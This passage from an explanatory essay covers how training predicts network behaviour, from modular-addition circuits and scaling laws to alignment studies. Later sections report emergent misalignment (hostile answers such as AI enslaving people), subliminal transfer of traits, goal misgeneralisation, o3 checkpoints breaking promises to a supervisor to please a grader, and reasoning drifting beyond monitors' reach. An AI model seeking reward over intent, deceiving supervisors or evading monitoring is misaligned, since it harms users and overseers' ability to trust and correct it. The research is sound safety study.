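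Knowing the starting weights makes it easier to predict which frequencies will last. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that the frequencies that last tend to be stronger in the starting weights. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each unit, and the winner depends on each one's initial strength and how well its waves in the input and output weights line up.

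Under Morwani and colleagues' theorem, these networks should use all 56 frequencies, but they used three to five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number depends on the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learn about $p/2$ frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a few, and the number grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

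They also proved that a handful is enough. If a network uses $m$ randomly chosen frequencies at equal strength, there is at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by more than $0.1m$ when

$$m > \frac{2\ln p}{\ln(10\pi) - 1}$$

This is four frequencies for $p = 113$, and only 12 for a modulus of about a million. But the proof doesn't explain why a trainable embedding makes networks learn so few frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know.

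In other tasks, the solutions are less evenly spread across training runs. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two shuffles of five objects into one. They concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. The basic ways to do this are called irreducible representations, and mathematicians have a complete list of them. They play the same role as frequencies. Across 50 random seeds, networks most often learned two of the six useful representations, but which ones and how many varied. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that all the networks draw on one family of solutions, but which ones a given network learns is partly arbitrary.

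One of their results counts against explaining everything by the size of the weights. The networks often learned a representation called "standard" rather than a similar one that would have performed better with weights of the same total size. The mechanism is also in dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same setup and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial one-by-one case. It instead found units that respond to cosets, which are whole sets of related shuffles.

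### Clocks and pizzas

A change of architecture can alter the method itself. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much of the attention mechanism was active. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the clock. It has to multiply values from the two inputs, and attention makes this easy. With attention fixed at a constant, networks instead used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza. It averages the two inputs' points on the circle, then uses absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute, to find the answer from the direction of the midpoint. The two methods give answer $c$ these scores:

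$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor lowers the pizza method's score for the right answer when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. The clock method gives this answer a score of 1 for both sums, while the pizza method gives it 0.90 for the first and 0.22 for the second. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. The full network avoids these errors by using several circles.

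Networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the relative strength of attention and the other layers. But only 34% of their successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and about 12% or less of the deeper ones did. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may also have used frequencies, but the two methods don't account for every run.

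McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow one more general method. Each first-layer unit responds when the answer lies in one region of its circle. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so only the right answer fits the responses at every frequency. Similarly, the two grid-cell modules in the corridor example identified a step from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, which is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem. A prime modulus has no such smaller divisors, so McCracken and colleagues call the networks' method an approximate version of the theorem. Their description also covers the cosets in the shuffling task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that clocks and pizzas compute the same function through different intermediate steps.

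Clock and pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail an algorithm includes, which Marr's middle level does not specify. The distinction is still useful because only the pizza formula predicts worse performance on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle.

The learning rule seems to affect how a network uses its frequencies more than which of the two methods it learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed only the learning rule and measured how much each network's confidence depends on the difference between the inputs, with a higher score meaning less dependence. Zhong and colleagues' clock network scored 0.85 and their pizza network 0.17. Every network that grokked under the new rules scored between 0.976 and 0.990, although one rule produced networks that relied on more frequencies.

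### Which questions each explanation answers

| Question | From the mechanism | From the training |
|---|---|---|
| Which features appear? | Waves of a few frequencies, found by inspection | Single-frequency waves, derived for a simplified network |
| Which frequencies does this network use? | 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Any are possible; the starting weights give a partial prediction |
| What happens if a unit or frequency is removed? | Removing a key frequency does damage, and removing another doesn't | No specific prediction |
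| What happens with another architecture? | Researchers have to inspect the new network | Less attention favours pizzas; trainable embeddings reduce the number of frequencies |
| Why does generalisation come late? | The circuit forms early, but memorised answers hide it | Weight decay slowly favours the cheaper solution |

Some of these answers are firmer than others. The evidence for the effects of architecture comes from training many networks, not from a theorem, and the explanation of the switch from pizza to clock relies on knowing that one method multiplies and the other doesn't. Answers about removal don't always carry over to other networks. In Rangamani (2025), *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, recurrent networks that add in a similar way performed almost as well when the researcher removed a single frequency, but much worse as he removed more.

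The waves appear in many different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found them in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a unit that almost perfectly matches a theoretical solution in a model that first has to look up the values of variables. Waves are therefore a good guess for the next network that learns modular addition, whatever its architecture.

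But nobody had derived them from the training recipe before researchers looked inside a trained network. Morwani and colleagues set out to explain a pattern that Nanda and colleagues had already found, so their derivation is more impressive as an explanation than as a forecast.

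## Forecasting large models from their training

Nobody forecast the waves in modular addition, but people routinely forecast a large language model's loss before training it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

### Extrapolating the loss

The forecasts rely on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

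$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became, because text is never fully predictable. Their estimates were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

DeepMind already had a much larger model called Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, which took roughly as much computing to train but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives these losses:

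| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 |

For Gopher, the term for limited data is 0.25 and the term for limited size is 0.05, so a smaller model trained on more text should do better. Chinchilla is such a model, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. The exact constants are less certain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 using data points recovered from a published graph. Their version predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap half as large as the original formula's.

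A scaling law predicts a large model's performance from that of smaller models built and trained in mostly the same way. If developers change the data or the architecture, they usually have to train a new set of small models and fit new constants.

### From loss to particular abilities

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, but abilities are harder to extrapolate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But larger models had been doing worse on one reasoning test, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

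In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 team forecast its models' scores on a science test in two steps. It first predicted how much probability a model would give to the right answers, then converted this into a score. The forecast for the largest model was only slightly too low, although the team had extrapolated across four orders of magnitude in computing. The second step also used older, larger Meta models, so the small training runs weren't enough by themselves.

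Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained in 2024 why the second step is difficult. Suppose a larger model doubles the probability of the right option on a multiple-choice question from 2% to 4%, but raises the probability of one wrong option from 1% to 5%. The model now gets the question wrong because the wrong option has become more probable than the right one. A forecast of the score therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

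In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how scores improve as loss falls, and found that a simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases. Biderman and colleagues report more recent successes in forecasting scores on some benchmarks, but say that researchers still rarely forecast other properties, such as social biases. A model's own early checkpoints predicted its memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did. A forecast from early checkpoints is useful during a training run, but it can't inform the decision to start one.

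### Predicting mistakes from the objective

Scaling laws make forecasts by extending a curve, but a theory can also predict something nobody has seen. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and inferred that Madagascar must have a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth over four decades later.

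*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) similarly starts from the problem language models are trained to solve, which is predicting the next word. Because of this training, Thomas McCoy, who had led the study of 100 copies of BERT, and four colleagues at Princeton expected models to do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers the original. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

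Bayes' rule shows why this could happen. Suppose a model's work on the letters favours the right message over a rival by 0.6 to 0.4. If the right message is also ten times as likely as the rival to appear in ordinary text, the combined odds are 6 to 0.4, and its probability is 94%. If it is ten times less likely, the odds are 0.6 to 4, and its probability is 13%. The likelihood of the text matters only because the work on the letters leaves some doubt. If that work favoured the right message by 0.999 to 0.001, even the less likely message would have a probability of 99%.

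This suggests that models working through the letters carefully should do better on unlikely messages but keep some of the bias. In 2024 McCoy's team tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

These scores are now out of date, since current models can write and run a few lines of code that decode any shift cipher. The argument predicted the direction of the error but not its size or how long the weakness would last. It is also based on next-word prediction, which is now only part of the training.

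### An objective that ignores the wording

Developers now train most leading models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematical or coding problem. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

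This objective supports a different forecast, about the reasoning that models write before they answer. Suppose a model can reach the same correct answer through ordinary English or through a private shorthand. A checker that tests only the answer gives both a reward of 1, so the objective doesn't favour English. Supervised fine-tuning on English reasoning does favour it, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the English text. That loss is 0.69 if the probability is a half and 4.6 if it is 1%.

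Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved a general version of this contrast, that a model's language can drift without limit under RLVR but not under supervised fine-tuning. People had already noticed strange language in models' reasoning, so Koller wasn't forecasting something new. The proof shows only that drift is possible. In Koller's experiments, it appeared when models learned reasoning tasks that the original model couldn't already be brought to do.

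Koller also proved that limiting drift limits the expected reward, and concluded that at the frontier of ability, developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without some loss of performance. The size of that loss matters in practice, because a developer might accept losing half a percentage point of accuracy for reasoning that people can read.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Fine-tuning has produced two of the biggest surprises. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. One such answer was that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

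Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. The training objective did not require these results, since a model could have fitted the examples by writing flawed code without changing in any other way.

In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour didn't appear, so the code alone doesn't explain it. In the original experiment, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user flawed code.

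Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later asked why training produces the broad change rather than the narrow one. They trained models on harmful medical advice and similar data, and had to add a penalty for changing answers on other subjects to get models that misbehaved only on the training subject. The broad solution fitted the data better for a weight change of the same size, and when they removed the penalty, training moved back towards it. This is the same sort of inductive bias that favours the circular method in modular addition. It helps explain the surprising result, but researchers had to train both kinds of model to find out which solution was more efficient.

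Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning that rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests on subjects not used in training.

### A liking for owls, passed on in numbers

The second surprise is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported later in 2025. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. A teacher with emergent misalignment passed on some of its misbehaviour in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

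The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose its score for owls is $a$ and its answer to a question about numbers is $ab$. The teacher starts with both weights at 1. Training it to score owls higher raises $a$ to 1.1, which also changes its answer about numbers from 1 to 1.1.

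Two students now take one step towards that answer of 1.1, with half the squared error as the objective and a learning rate of 0.5:

| Student's starting weights | Answer about numbers before training | Owl score before | Owl score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, like the teacher | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.05 |

The students gave the same answer about numbers at first, and both moved towards the teacher's answer. But the preference for owls increased only in the student that had the same starting point as the teacher.

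Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Let $\Delta\theta_T$ be the teacher's change in weights, $\Delta\theta_S$ the student's, $\eta$ the student's learning rate and $J$ the table of slopes of the student's outputs as each weight changes. For small steps and squared error,

$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's step went down the gradient of some loss, such as one that penalizes not liking owls, the student's step will lower that loss too, unless the dot product of the two steps is exactly zero. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on.

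The theorem requires the teacher and student to start from identical weights, the teacher to take one small gradient step, and the student to take one small step towards the teacher's full outputs. The experiments with language models didn't meet the last two conditions. The researchers gave the owl teacher its preference with an instruction, which left its weights unchanged, while the misaligned teacher's weights had changed over many steps of fine-tuning. The students also took many steps, and they trained only on sampled, filtered text. The theorem suggests why a shared start helps, but it doesn't predict how strongly a student will pick up a preference from a given set of numbers. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later traced much of the effect to the small share of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens.

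Developers often train cheaper models on the output of more capable ones. Qureshi notes, in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both surprises, that removing the more capable model's visibly bad outputs may not be enough. This limits the use of data filtering, which worked for hazardous biology, where the unwanted knowledge was in documents that a filter could recognise.

Ai2, which develops the open Olmo models, reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's training data and code to predict how a model's behaviour would change. Goodfire also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. It could do this because Ai2 had published the whole recipe for the stage of training that Goodfire studied.

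### The coin and the right-hand wall

In reinforcement learning, the objective doesn't determine what the model is pursuing, even when the model behaves exactly as its developers want throughout training.

The classic example is a game-playing agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues described in 2022. It was trained on a simple video game in which it ran and jumped to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't favour either one. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still played well but pursued the wrong goal. The BERT networks, similarly, could have learned either a shortcut or a rule.

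The agent made the mistake less often when training was more varied, with the coin somewhere else in a small share of the levels. Pursuing the two goals earns different rewards only in those levels.

This remedy may not work for large language models, because they can know a lot about how people train them. However varied the training tasks are, a grader scores the result of each one. A model that tries to work out what the grader rewards will do at least as well in training as one that tries to do what its developers intended, and better where the grader makes mistakes.

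### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish reward-seeking models from those that get high rewards through habit, without representing a grader. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

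To measure it, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

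They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, using 14 coding evaluations and harmless matters of style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the documents set the grader against another authority, models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leaders, the results changed comparatively little, so the growing sensitivity was mostly to the grader.

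The method also gave a high score to a model that should have one. After researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These are strong results for one model family, but the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others, and further safety training might have changed it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 was trained with a different recipe, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it does mean that knowing a model had reinforcement learning isn't enough to predict reward-seeking.

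### How a trait spreads without a reward

To predict a large model's traits from its training, researchers need to know which features of training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this need as a reason for the organisation's change of direction, since tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Give every possible response a score $s$ for the trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes that response's probability. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

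$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The first term is positive if the responses that became more likely tend to have more of the trait. The second term covers changes in the scores. It is zero for any trait people can judge from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same response gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it.

Suppose a model follows a user's hint in four answers out of ten. Two of those four are right, and so are two of the other six. A training step then makes each right answer 15% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely. The share of answers that follow the hint becomes

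$$\frac{2 \times 1.15 + 2 \times 0.9}{10} = 0.41$$

It rose from 40% to 41%, although the reward depended only on being right. If just one of the four had been right, a similar step would have lowered it.

Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered arithmetic questions with four options and a suggested answer in each prompt. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestions were right. They then tested the model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. When at least half of the training suggestions had been right, the model followed almost every wrong one. A model that can't do the arithmetic does better by following suggestions that are right half the time than by guessing, which is right only a quarter of the time.

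The sum of the equation's step-by-step estimates closely matched the measured change. The equation follows from the definitions and has to hold, so the match shows only that the researchers can estimate its terms from a limited sample of responses. This is useful for monitoring, but calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the step. To forecast the change, the researchers would have to predict which traits will be associated with reward.

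Soubki and colleagues suggest that hitchhiking could explain emergent misalignment. Hitchhiking could describe the rise in hostile answers, but the equation doesn't explain why training Betley's model on code should change its answers to questions it never trained on.

### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) tries to identify the pressures behind such changes. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research use a framework called trait selection decomposition, which breaks a change in how often a trait appears into separate, measurable training pressures. They checked it on a range of models and reinforcement-learning set-ups.

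The framework predicts that, with the amount of computing fixed, training on a greater variety of tasks should favour strategies that work across all of them, such as reward-seeking. If training includes 1,000 successful attempts at a single kind of task, it could reinforce a habit that suits that task 1,000 times, and it could reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader will reward just as often. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specialised habit can be reinforced only ten times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times.

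*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the two outcomes was nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking required roughly the same multiple of extra variety.

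If this is right, the remedy for the coin-seeking agent, more varied training, could make reward-seeking worse. Moving the coin separates "get the coin" from "go right", but adding more graded tasks separates "do what the developers intend" from "do what the grader rewards" only if the grader penalises the second. Trying to do what the user asked is also a strategy that works across tasks, so variety doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over it. Which of them spreads depends partly on how common each is before reinforcement learning begins and on how often the grader rewards something nobody wanted.

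The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it directly, because Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints of one run. To test it directly, researchers would train some models on a few kinds of task and others on many, with the same amount of compute, and then change what each model believes about its grader.
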